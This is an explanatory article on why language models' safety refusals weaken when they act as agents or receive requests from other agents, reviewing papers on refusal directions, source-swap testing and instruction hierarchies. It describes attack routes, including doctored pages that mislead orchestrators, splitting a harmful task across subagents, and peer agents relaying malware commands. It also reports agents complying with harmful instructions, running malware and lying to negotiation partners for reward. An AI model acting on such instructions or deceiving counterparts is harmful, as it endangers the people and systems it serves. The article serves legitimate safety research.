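# Training language models to keep safety behavior in multi-agent settings

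## Why safety training with human users may not carry over to other agents

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word or word-piece at a time. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse those that would cause harm. Most of this safety training has covered one situation, a person typing into a chat. Many models now work as agents, which act over many steps by calling tools (such as a search engine or an order form) or by sending messages, sometimes to other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of at least two AI agents that make their own decisions, may each know things the others do not, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests from people does not always refuse them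 in such a network.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Developers mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts that each come with a polite refusal, then adjust the model's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\Big]$$

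Here x is the prompt, y is the example response, and π is the probability the model gives to each next token of that response. The quantity is small when the model was already likely to write the refusal. The model needs few such examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

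In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded older models such as o3 for refusing when they should. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this for GPT-5. One grader gives the response a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, another gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is r = h · s. Detailed instructions for a bomb receive no reward, however helpful they are, because s is 0. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, so it receives less reward than a refusal that gives its reason and offers a lawful alternative. Both graders look at the prompt and the final response, which make up the whole exchange in a chat. An agent can also take actions before its final response, such as placing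 an order, and these graders don't check those actions.

The conversations used in safety training have been narrow in range. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the environments for harmlessness were chats with a user and contained no tool calls. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, adds that the baseline environments in a later experiment covered many topics but mostly put the harmful request in the user's message, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a business places before a conversation).

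### A purchasing task

Suppose a manager at a research company asks an AI system to restock a chemistry laboratory for less than $20,000. An orchestrator agent splits the task between two subagents. The research subagent looks up suppliers and prices, and the ordering subagent fills in forms and places orders. One supplier has its own sales agent, which bargains with the ordering subagent. The sales agent is a peer agent, meaning it works for somebody else and has no authority over the buyer's agents.

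Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats an orchestrator as an operator or user for its subagents. This makes the orchestrator their principal, a party whose instructions they should follow within limits. The orchestrator should treat what the subagents send back as information. An agent that negotiates for another person is not a principal.

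Each model receives a single long sequence of text, with no separate chart of the other agents' roles. Special markers in the text separate the system prompt, the user's turns, the model's own turns and the results of tool calls. The system's developer chooses which of these parts will hold another agent's messages. In the setup that *Building an internal agent* describes, an agent calls a tool with a subagent's name, a prompt and some files, and the prompt becomes the subagent's user message, after the subagent's own system prompt. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced for communication between agents, gives every message the role "user" or "agent". The client that starts a request may itself be an agent, so a message from a stranger's software can be labeled "user". Some products mark the sender more clearly. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes messages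 between one person's own sessions of a coding tool. Each message arrives with the sender's name and usually a reply address, and the receiving model is told that it did not come from the user.

For the purchasing task, a plausible arrangement is this:

| Message | Where it appears in the receiver's input |
|---|---|
| Manager asks the orchestrator to restock the laboratory | User turn |
| Orchestrator tells the ordering subagent what to buy | User turn, below the subagent's system prompt and tool list |
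| Research subagent reports prices to the orchestrator | Tool result |
| Sales agent makes the ordering subagent an offer | Tool result, or a user turn if the sales agent opened the exchange |

In the second row and sometimes the fourth, a model's text appears where a human's text appeared during training. One response is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources to settle conflicts between instructions.

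Safety can fail here in three ways. The simplest is that a subagent obeys a harmful instruction from another agent. For example, the orchestrator, perhaps after reading a doctored web page, tells the ordering subagent to declare a false purpose for a restricted chemical. The subagent does so, although it would have refused the same request from the manager. Researchers need to measure separately how often models comply with other agents in this way.

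The harm may also be invisible to any single agent. Someone who wants the ingredients for a poison can have each subagent buy one of them, so that each order looks like a routine laboratory purchase. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They deliberately anticipate threats, and many of those they list have not yet been widely seen in practice.

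The last failure comes from training itself. If the company trains its ordering subagent on thousands of negotiations and rewards low prices, the subagent may learn that lying to sales agents increases its reward, even if the data contains no harmful requests.

### Why a refusal can depend on format

In the fine-tuning formula above, x is the whole prompt, including the markers, the system prompt and any list of tools. The formula doesn't separate the harmful content of x from the rest of the prompt. If every refusal in the training data follows a bare user message, the model can learn to refuse based on both the harmful content and the bare-message format. Even within a chat, refusals can depend strongly on surface cues. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a single pair of prompts, chosen to make the point, that ask o3 for the same firing-circuit calculations for a pyrotechnic charge.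 o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

Better evidence comes from white-box studies, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. They build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which computed a direction for each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average internal activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing this direction from a model's activity largely disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. The activations were measured at the template markers that follow the user's instruction, so the measure is tied to the chat format. Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction,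 but projecting a new request's activation onto this one still gives a usable score.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used that score to find out which part of an agent's input weakens refusal. They took 400 harmful tool-use requests and had a model make a benign version of each with as few changes as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers then took the refusal direction from chat inputs, kept it fixed, and added the agent's components one at a time. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation).

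| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| + agent role description | 0.933 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| + instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.863 |
| + tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.815 | 0.786 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.845 |
| Specifications filled with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.827 | 0.770 |
| Chat padded to the agent input's length | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.867 |

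Telling the model that it is an agent has almost no effect. The tool specifications cause the largest single drop in all three models, though the drop is only 0.077 for Qwen and 0.070 for Mistral. The last three rows suggest that this drop comes mostly from the format of the specifications, which are normally written in JSON, a machine-readable layout of braces and field names. Giving the same information in plain text restores most of the separation, while putting meaningless words in the JSON layout leaves it low. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training has paired this layout with taking action so often that it has become a cue to act. They did not test that explanation, but they did test whether the internal shift matters. When they subtracted the shift from Llama's activity, refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting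 twice as much made 77.5% of outputs invalid.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) covers more models. It tested eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on five versions of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the tasks in plain conversation and 96.3% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools. With the tools visible and an instruction to reply in ordinary English, it refused 39.5%, or 55.1% once the researchers removed a conflicting line about emitting tool calls. When told to act, it refused 9.6%. Every model refused less when told to act than in conversation, by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 (Llama-3.1-8B). Refusal rates in conversation poorly predicted refusal rates when told to act, since most of the models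 refused around 90% or more in the first case but anywhere from 10% to 79% in the second.

The two papers explain the cause differently, but much of the difference is wording. Pan and colleagues describe a weakened refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues say that the model still represents the harm but fails to turn it into a refusal. Both compute a direction from harmful minus benign requests, and they get similar numbers on Llama-3.1-8B. The chat direction separates tool inputs with an AUROC of 0.740 in one paper and 0.809 in the other, and a direction fitted to tool inputs reaches 0.834 and 0.892. So the information about harm is still present, but the chat direction captures it less well. Rodríguez and colleagues add that at equal levels of this harm signal, the model refuses less with tools than without, and that the gap is widest for requests it represents as only mildly harmful.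 Safety training therefore probably doesn't need to teach the model what is harmful, only to act on what it already represents.

Refusals also break more easily when models have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took prompts that a model refused both with tools and in conversation, then ran an automated search for small text changes that would overturn each refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in conversation. The gap was much smaller for Ministral-3-8B, at 100% and 92%. The study is limited by its use of different measures of compliance, detecting tool calls in one setting and using a judge model in the other. It also switched off extended reasoning where possible, and its results don't show which stage of training created the gap.

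A model can even write a refusal and still make the tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models one web-retrieval tool and 296 harmful requests. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. The models in these white-box studies are mostly small, because the method needs access to the weights, but the behavior also appears in a commercial system. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the time on three image-and-text safety benchmarks, and 48.2% of the time in its own agentic vision mode.

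These experiments show that an agent's surroundings weaken refusals, which matters for the ordering subagent because it has a tool list. None of them varied who sent the request, so they don't show whether a message from an orchestrator weakens refusals further.

### What training can and cannot be expected to do

Safety training tends to carry over poorly to new formats, but there are exceptions. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 benign examples, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, the rate of harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while at least 94.9% of benign calls were still made. Results for the other four were not clear-cut, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for benign requests. The study is a pilot that used one training recipe and one run per model.

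Anthropic's results on whether chat training carries over to agentic settings are also mixed. Adding tool definitions and varied system prompts to its chat environments improved behavior in agentic tests, even though the tools were useless for the task. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misaligned behavior substantial, while the shorter account describes a small but significant gain in how fast the model improved. Yet a small set of plain chats, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, also improved behavior in those tests. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and did not measure whether the model refuses another agent's requests.

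"Multi-agent training" can mean two things. In the first, several models help train a single model, with one drafting prompts, another attacking and a third grading. Anthropic made its ethical-advice chats in roughly this way, with Claude drafting, reviewing and rewriting them, but the resulting data still showed one assistant talking with one user. The second prepares a model to work among agents, so that the ordering subagent interacts with orchestrators and sales agents before it is deployed. A developer can do both, but success with the first kind is no evidence that the model is prepared to work among other agents.

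Some safeguards require no training. Pan and colleagues also built SafeKeep, which has the model judge each request against plain-text tool descriptions before the agent may act. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%, compared with 45.0% for the same check with JSON descriptions. Developers can also restrict which tools a subagent may use. Anthropic's Claude Code allows this, and it also prevents a message from another session from approving a pending permission request. Training has to cover the harmful actions that such controls don't block. For example, a $20,000 spending limit stops spending above it no matter who asks, but it doesn't block a $300 order with a false declaration of purpose.

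## Measuring whether refusals hold when another agent asks

Before training, a developer needs to know whether the model treats a harmful request differently when it comes from another agent instead of a person. The most direct check is a source-swap test, in which the developer gives the model the same harmful request several times, changes only the apparent sender, and compares how often the model complies with each sender.

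### The source-swap test

In the purchasing task, the request might be to order a restricted chemical and declare a false purpose for it. The ordering subagent gets this request in four versions: as a message from the manager, inside a tool result, as an assignment from the orchestrator, and as a message from the supplier's sales agent. The wording, system prompt, tool list and sampling settings stay the same in all four. A tool result has to follow a tool call, so every version should open with the same harmless call. Otherwise the tool-result version would have a longer history than the others.

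Suppose the test has N requests and runs each one K times per source. Let c be 1 if the model does the harmful thing on run k of request i from source s, and 0 if it does not. The compliance rate for a source, and its difference from the rate for users, are

$$C_s = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{i,s,k}, \qquad \Delta_s = C_s - C_{\text{user}}$$

If Δ for peers is 0.05, the model complies with peers 5 percentage points more often than with users. A Δ of zero is not reassuring by itself, since a model that obeys everybody also scores zero, so C has to appear next to it. (A low C and a Δ near zero for every source together amount to source-invariant refusal, which the next section considers as a training target.)

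The test also needs harmless requests in all four positions. Some models ignore any instruction inside a tool result because they treat tool results as information. Such a model will look safe in that position, but it would have ignored a harmless instruction too, so the result doesn't measure whether it refuses harmful requests.

Using the same requests for every source makes the comparison more sensitive. With one run per source, only the requests whose outcome changes between sources contribute to Δ. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the model complies with 14 only when a peer asks and with 4 only when the user asks. Then Δ is (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points. If the source made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, by the exact McNemar test.

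A peer agent's message can arrive in a user turn or a tool result, depending on the software. If a model refuses peers and users at different rates, the cause could therefore be the message's position or the sender's identity. A further comparison can separate these effects by keeping the message in the user turn and changing only the sender's name.

### Wording, roles and tools

Most published comparisons change several things along with the sender. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in a controlled experiment. The experiment used 30 harmful scenarios, each in a blunt version and one that reads like routine office work. For example, a transfer of $5,000 to an attacker becomes the payment of a vendor's invoice. A planner model then turned the request into steps for an executor model.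 The table gives the executor's compliance rate in four of the five conditions.

| What the executor receives | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Request reworded as routine work | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output for the reworded request, sent as a user message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
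| Planner's output for the reworded request, presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

The step from the third row to the fourth comes closest to changing only the sender. It raises compliance by 15.6 points for DeepSeek, 11.1 for Gemini and 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini, and lowers it by 16.7 for Claude. But the executor's system prompt in the last row also includes a claim that the planner has validated and approved the task. When Liu and colleagues told the executor to evaluate the task independently instead, compliance fell sharply, which suggests that the claim of approval accounts for much of the compliance.

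Rewording the request had a larger effect than this for GPT-4o-mini (21.1 points) and a slightly larger one for Gemini (14.4 points). However, nobody checked each scenario to confirm that the reworded request still had the same harmful goal, and paying an invoice is not harmful on its face. Some of the increase may come from models carrying out tasks that look legitimate.

The overall compliance rate can also mask opposing effects within the system. GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3% of blunt requests and 43.3% of reworded requests that went through the whole pipeline. The rates matched because rewording raised compliance and the planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it again, mainly by refusing. The executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner produced steps. The planner probably refused the most blatant scenarios, so the second figure partly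 reflects which ones were left. Still, a low compliance rate for a pipeline like this is weak evidence about the executor, which often received no workable request.

Tool access can easily confound a test by accident. Rodríguez and colleagues found that visible tools alone weaken refusals, so comparing a user in plain chat with an orchestrator whose subagent has tools will make the effect of the tools look like an effect of the orchestrator. The number of tool calls matters too. In an example from *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Qwen3-VL refuses to explain how to disable a door lock when it has no tools, but explains it after making five tool calls. The paper attributes this to the original request losing prominence as tool outputs accumulate.

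Scoring can also create a false difference. A subagent that fails to place an illegal order because the form returned an error has not refused. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a rubric that counts any attempt to use a tool as compliance, even if the tool fails, and treats a wrong or irrelevant answer as incompetence. The AgentHarm judge prompt reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also excludes messages about technical problems from refusals. But that scorer reads only the model's messages, and it marks a whole run as refused if any message is a refusal. Nawal and colleagues found mixed responses that pair a written refusal with a harmful tool call, and the scorer would count these as safe. A source-swap test should therefore score actions and text separately.

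The measured compliance rate also depends on the judge model. Liu and colleagues' main judge labeled 13 to 28 percentage points more outputs as compliance than two alternative judges did. The conditions ranked in the same order under all three judges, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate.

### When a peer agent passes on malware

In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that can run commands on a computer would install malware on it. In the direct condition, the malicious instruction was in the user's message. In the retrieved-text condition, it was in a document that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. In the peer condition, one agent read such a document and passed the instruction to a second agent, which had access to the command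 line.

The paper's versions report very different results. The last column below comes from adding up the latest version's detailed results, which cover six prompts for each of 18 models.

| Condition | Models that complied, earlier version | Models that complied, latest version | Model–prompt pairs that succeeded, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
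| Retrieved text | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

In the earlier version, models resist direct requests from users best, retrieved documents less well and requests from peer agents worst. In the latest version, more models are vulnerable to direct requests than to retrieved text, and the gap between direct and peer requests shrinks from 41 points to 6. The list of models changed slightly, but the results probably differ mainly because the latest version makes more attempts. The earlier version used a single malicious command, while the latest combines three commands with two messages and counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six prompts works. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, resisted every attack in the earlier version but counts as vulnerable to direct requests in the latest because one of the six prompts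 worked.

At the prompt level, some models still complied more often when the request came through a peer. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware for two of six prompts when they came directly and five of six when they came through a peer. Claude Sonnet 4 went from one to four, and Llama 4 from none to four. Models that already complied with most direct prompts could not get much worse, and several complied slightly less often with a peer. So peer requests did weaken refusals in a few of the more resistant models under these conditions, but "100% comply with a peer" overstates the effect.

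The conditions differ in wording and role as well as sender. In the earlier version, the direct request asked the agent to assess whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The second agent in the peer condition was not asked to do this, and its system prompt said that other agents invoke it to complete specific operations. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that, because the agents have matching internal structures, trust between agents causes the gap, but the differences in wording and role could account for part of it.

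That system prompt makes it the second agent's job to carry out other agents' instructions, so the caller is closer to an orchestrator than to a stranger's sales agent, and following its ordinary instructions is correct. The test therefore shows that an agent with a legitimate chain of command often carries out a harmful instruction that comes through it. The ordering subagent faces the same danger when its orchestrator has read a doctored web page. The test does not show that models trust any agent that contacts them. It also does not show whether they recognized the command as malicious and ran it anyway, or never examined it.

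A follow-up with three of the models shows why inability needs its own category. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool that could only check a network connection. Direct and retrieved attacks still succeeded by slipping extra instructions into the tool's input. The peer attacks all failed because the second agent copied out only the network address it needed. Nothing in that behavior suggests a refusal, and the peer attack worked on all three models again when the tool was more flexible.

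### Delegation in newer models

Newer studies mostly compare a single agent with a whole system, which is a broader comparison than the source-swap test. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful tasks to six models, first alone and then as an orchestrator that could delegate to a subagent running the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone, and its subagent fully carried out 77.6%. For GPT-5 the figures were 22.5% and 36.7%, and the subagent's figure rose to 61.2% when the orchestrator was more permissive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% for the subagent.

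These increases need careful interpretation because the orchestrator's system prompt included pressure to finish the task, such as a deadline, and the single agent's did not. The subagent's score also measures whether it carried out the instruction it received, which the orchestrator may already have cleaned up. GPT-5's orchestrator passed on harmful intent in only 2.0% of tasks and a cleaned-up version in 69.4%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the cleaning was often incomplete, but some of the 36.7% could be harmless work. This problem affects DeepSeek's result less. Its orchestrator sent cleaned-up instructions in 24.5% of tasks, and even if the subagent completed all of those harmlessly, harmful completions would still make up 53.1% of all tasks, compared with 30.6% for the single agent.

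When Ying and colleagues gave the subagents tools, GPT-5 made malicious tool calls in 34.7% of tasks, DeepSeek in 65.3% and Claude in none. These calls are harder to dismiss as harmless work. But the single agents had no tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of delegation from that of tools.

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide a framework for making cleaner comparisons by changing one layer at a time. The six layers are the agents and their connections, the task environment, the attack, the defense, the order in which agents act, and the scoring. In one experiment, they gave 100 harmful web-browsing tasks to a single agent, to a "star" in which an orchestrator directs specialists, and to a "mesh" in which agents work as peers. The table shows how often each system completed the tasks.

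| Model | Single agent | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% |

Qwen's 19-point increase in the star (95% interval 7 to 31) is the only one clearly larger than chance would explain. ORBIT also separates refusing from trying and failing, which makes Qwen look worse. Alone, it refused 58% of the tasks before planning any harmful step. In the star it refused 14%, and in another 41% it took harmful actions without finishing the task. A security reminder in the system prompt cut Qwen's completions in the star from 36% to 7%, a bigger change than adding an orchestrator made. If the system prompt varies in a source-swap test, its effect could therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of changing the source.

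Whether a multi-agent system completes more or fewer harmful tasks than a single agent depends on the system's design as well as on the model. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single GPT-4o agent with five multi-agent designs on four benchmarks. On a benchmark of harmful code, the single agent fully completed 62.5% of tasks, while Magentic-One, a centralized system, completed 83.7% and a decentralized system built with LangGraph completed 24.5%. On AgentHarm, Magentic-One was safer than the single agent, completing 29% of tasks compared with 57.3%.

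The paper also introduces DHARMA, a measure that records where a refusal happened and whether the system respected it. On AgentHarm, the LangGraph orchestrator stopped 78.7% of tasks itself. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator stopped only 3.5%, and subagents stopped 52%. Magentic-One had no instruction to halt when its orchestrator declined to write a plan, so it called the subagents anyway. Orchestrators also sometimes ignored a subagent's refusal and gave the job to another subagent. Training the ordering subagent to refuse therefore achieves little if the orchestrator then asks a different agent.

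A paired design can isolate the effect of the channel a message arrives through. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) uses one with false claims instead of harmful requests. For each of 180 items, it delivers the same fabrication from the same retrieval subagent once as a tool result and once as a peer message. It uses the paired test described above in its comparisons across 13 models. In its tests of whole systems, harm grew as the subagent became weaker relative to the orchestrator, and nearly vanished when the two were equally strong. Accepting a false claim is a different failure from obeying a harmful order, so the results don't carry over directly to refusals, but the same design would work for harmful requests.

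Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from Petri 3.0, an open-source tool in which an investigator model probes another model by simulating users and tools. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran it with 346 starting scenarios. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all metrics. In a light review focused on attempts to compromise AI safety measures, the testers found one clear instance of seriously concerning high-stakes behavior, in which another AI system had started the bad behavior and Opus 4.8 followed its instructions.

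A single case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the system card doesn't say how many scenarios had another AI making the request. The case does show that the failure can persist in a model that does well on nearly everything else. The scenarios were also entirely simulated, and in a separate check on its own audits, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily told simulated sessions from real ones. That leaves some doubt about how the model would behave with a real agent. Anthropic's internal audit now includes a measure for requests that appear to come from another AI instance and ask the model to undermine safeguards or copy its own weights to an unauthorized server.

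### How many trials are enough

A refusal rate that sounds high can be poor protection for a busy agent. If the ordering subagent refuses 98% of harmful requests from other agents, and 50 such requests reach it independently, the chance that it complies at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

It is reasonable to treat refusals as independent for 50 unrelated requests, but not when one request goes to 50 copies of the same model, because the copies share their weaknesses. In the extreme case, 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average refusal rate is still 98%, but a randomly chosen request sent to 50 copies now has a 2% chance of causing any failure, and when it does, all 50 copies fail. More generally, if the average rate stays fixed, differences between requests make at least one failure less likely and mass failure more likely. An attacker who can try requests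 in advance will look for the ones that always work, so a high average refusal rate gives little assurance against such an attacker. If the copies read one another's messages, one agent's compliance may also persuade the next to comply.

The same arithmetic determines the size of the test. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

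$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 3,000 trials puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. As a single agent in ORBIT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had zero failures in 100 trials, which is consistent with a rate near 3%. At that rate, 50 independent requests would produce at least one failure 78% of the time.

The 3,000 trials must also differ from one another. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 results. But if the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test has sampled only about 30 cases, and the bound for a new scenario is close to 10%. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by averaging the three runs of each scenario before testing for significance, which left them with 30 data points per condition instead of 90. A developer with a fixed budget should usually add scenarios before adding repeats.

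## Deciding what the model should do with messages from other agents

A source-swap test may show that the ordering subagent complies more often with its orchestrator than with a supplier's sales agent. This is correct for harmless requests, because the orchestrator assigns the work, but it is a fault for harmful ones. Before writing training examples, a developer therefore needs a rule for each case: an instruction hierarchy, which sets who may direct the model, and source-invariant refusal, which sets what the model won't do for anyone. Researchers have trained models to follow instruction hierarchies since 2024. The nearest tests for source-invariant refusal concern jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

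### Stating the rules precisely

One way to define a hierarchy is as a set of allowed responses that shrinks with each instruction. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the message sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source i, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

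Suppose the system prompt restricts the ordering subagent to approved suppliers, and the orchestrator asks for ten liters of acetone at the lowest price. The subagent can satisfy both, so the set shrinks to orders of acetone from the cheapest approved supplier. If a web page then tells it to use an unapproved supplier, no remaining response would satisfy that instruction, and the set stays as it was. With k sources and a small tolerance δ, a model π follows the hierarchy on input x if its response y almost always falls in the last set:

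$$\pi_\theta(y \in \mathcal{B}_k \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

For source-invariant refusal, let r(q, s) be the probability that the model refuses request q when it comes from source s. The condition is

$$r_\theta(q, s) = r_\theta(q, s') \quad \text{and} \quad r_\theta(q, s) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every harmful } q \text{ and all sources } s, s'$$

Requiring a refusal rate of at least 1 − ε for every source rules out a model that obeys everybody, and it also keeps the rates for different sources close together. If a model refuses at least 98% of the time whoever asks, its rates for any two sources can differ by at most 2 percentage points. Equal rates matter more while refusals are still unreliable, because an attacker will send the request through whichever source the model refuses least.

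One policy can meet both conditions if the hierarchy starts with only the responses that do no serious harm in the situation. Call this set N and let B₀ = N. N is never empty, because the model can always decline. Each later step can only remove responses, so no instruction can bring a harmful one back, whatever its rank. The harm check has to come first. If the model first applied an orchestrator's instruction to falsify a form, only responses that falsify the form would remain. None of them is in N, so the formula would discard the harm check because no remaining response could pass it.

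The formula needs another change for agents, because only principals should contribute a set Cᵢ. Otherwise, a stranger can add requirements as long as they don't contradict the existing ones. If the sales agent writes "add a carrying case to the order", and nobody has forbidden carrying cases, the set shrinks to responses that buy one. The sales agent's message can still help the subagent find out which responses satisfy its principals, for instance by quoting a price.

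### Training a model to rank its sources

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's text can reach private data and functions. To fix this, they ranked system messages first, user messages second, and tool results third. If the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to ignore those that conflicted with them or asked for an unrelated task.

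OpenAI later added a rank for developers between system and user. Its 2026 dataset, IH-Challenge, is used to train models on all four ranks with reinforcement learning. Each task contains a high-ranked instruction, a blank for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the response. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the target model, gets the checker's result, and revises the message, repeating until it stops or runs out of attempts. The target model then answers the final prompt several times, and training makes the answers that pass the check more likely.

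Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that failures would usually come from following the wrong source rather than from the task's difficulty. They checked responses with programs because a model can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes. To keep the model from learning to refuse whenever it sees a password, they included some tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing counts as a failure on these tasks. Leaving them out raised the average safety score from 0.957 to 0.974 but cut the helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613.

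The table shows what the full training did to GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
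| Chat answers preferred to those of the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers are the hardest test here because they could revise their attacks and earned a bounty for success. They made an average of 52 attempts per task on the trained model, compared with 33 on the original. The perfect score on prompt injection is weaker evidence because that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

Most of the other tests differ from the training tasks and need a judge model to score them, so Guo and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement on them to generalization. But performance on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve. Gains for some pairs of ranks evidently don't guarantee gains for every pair, including those created by adding a rank for other agents.

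Other papers change the number of ranks or the source of the examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a loss that penalizes severe violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each. The two outputs become the preferred and rejected responses, so no model has to write either.

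### The harmful order from a trusted orchestrator

IH-Challenge's hierarchy has no rank for other agents. An orchestrator's assignment usually sits in the subagent's user turn, so it gets the user's rank. Suppose a doctored web page misleads the orchestrator into telling a purchasing subagent to buy a restricted chemical and declare a false purpose. If the hierarchy starts from all possible responses and the system prompt doesn't forbid this, the instruction conflicts with nothing, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would always place the order.

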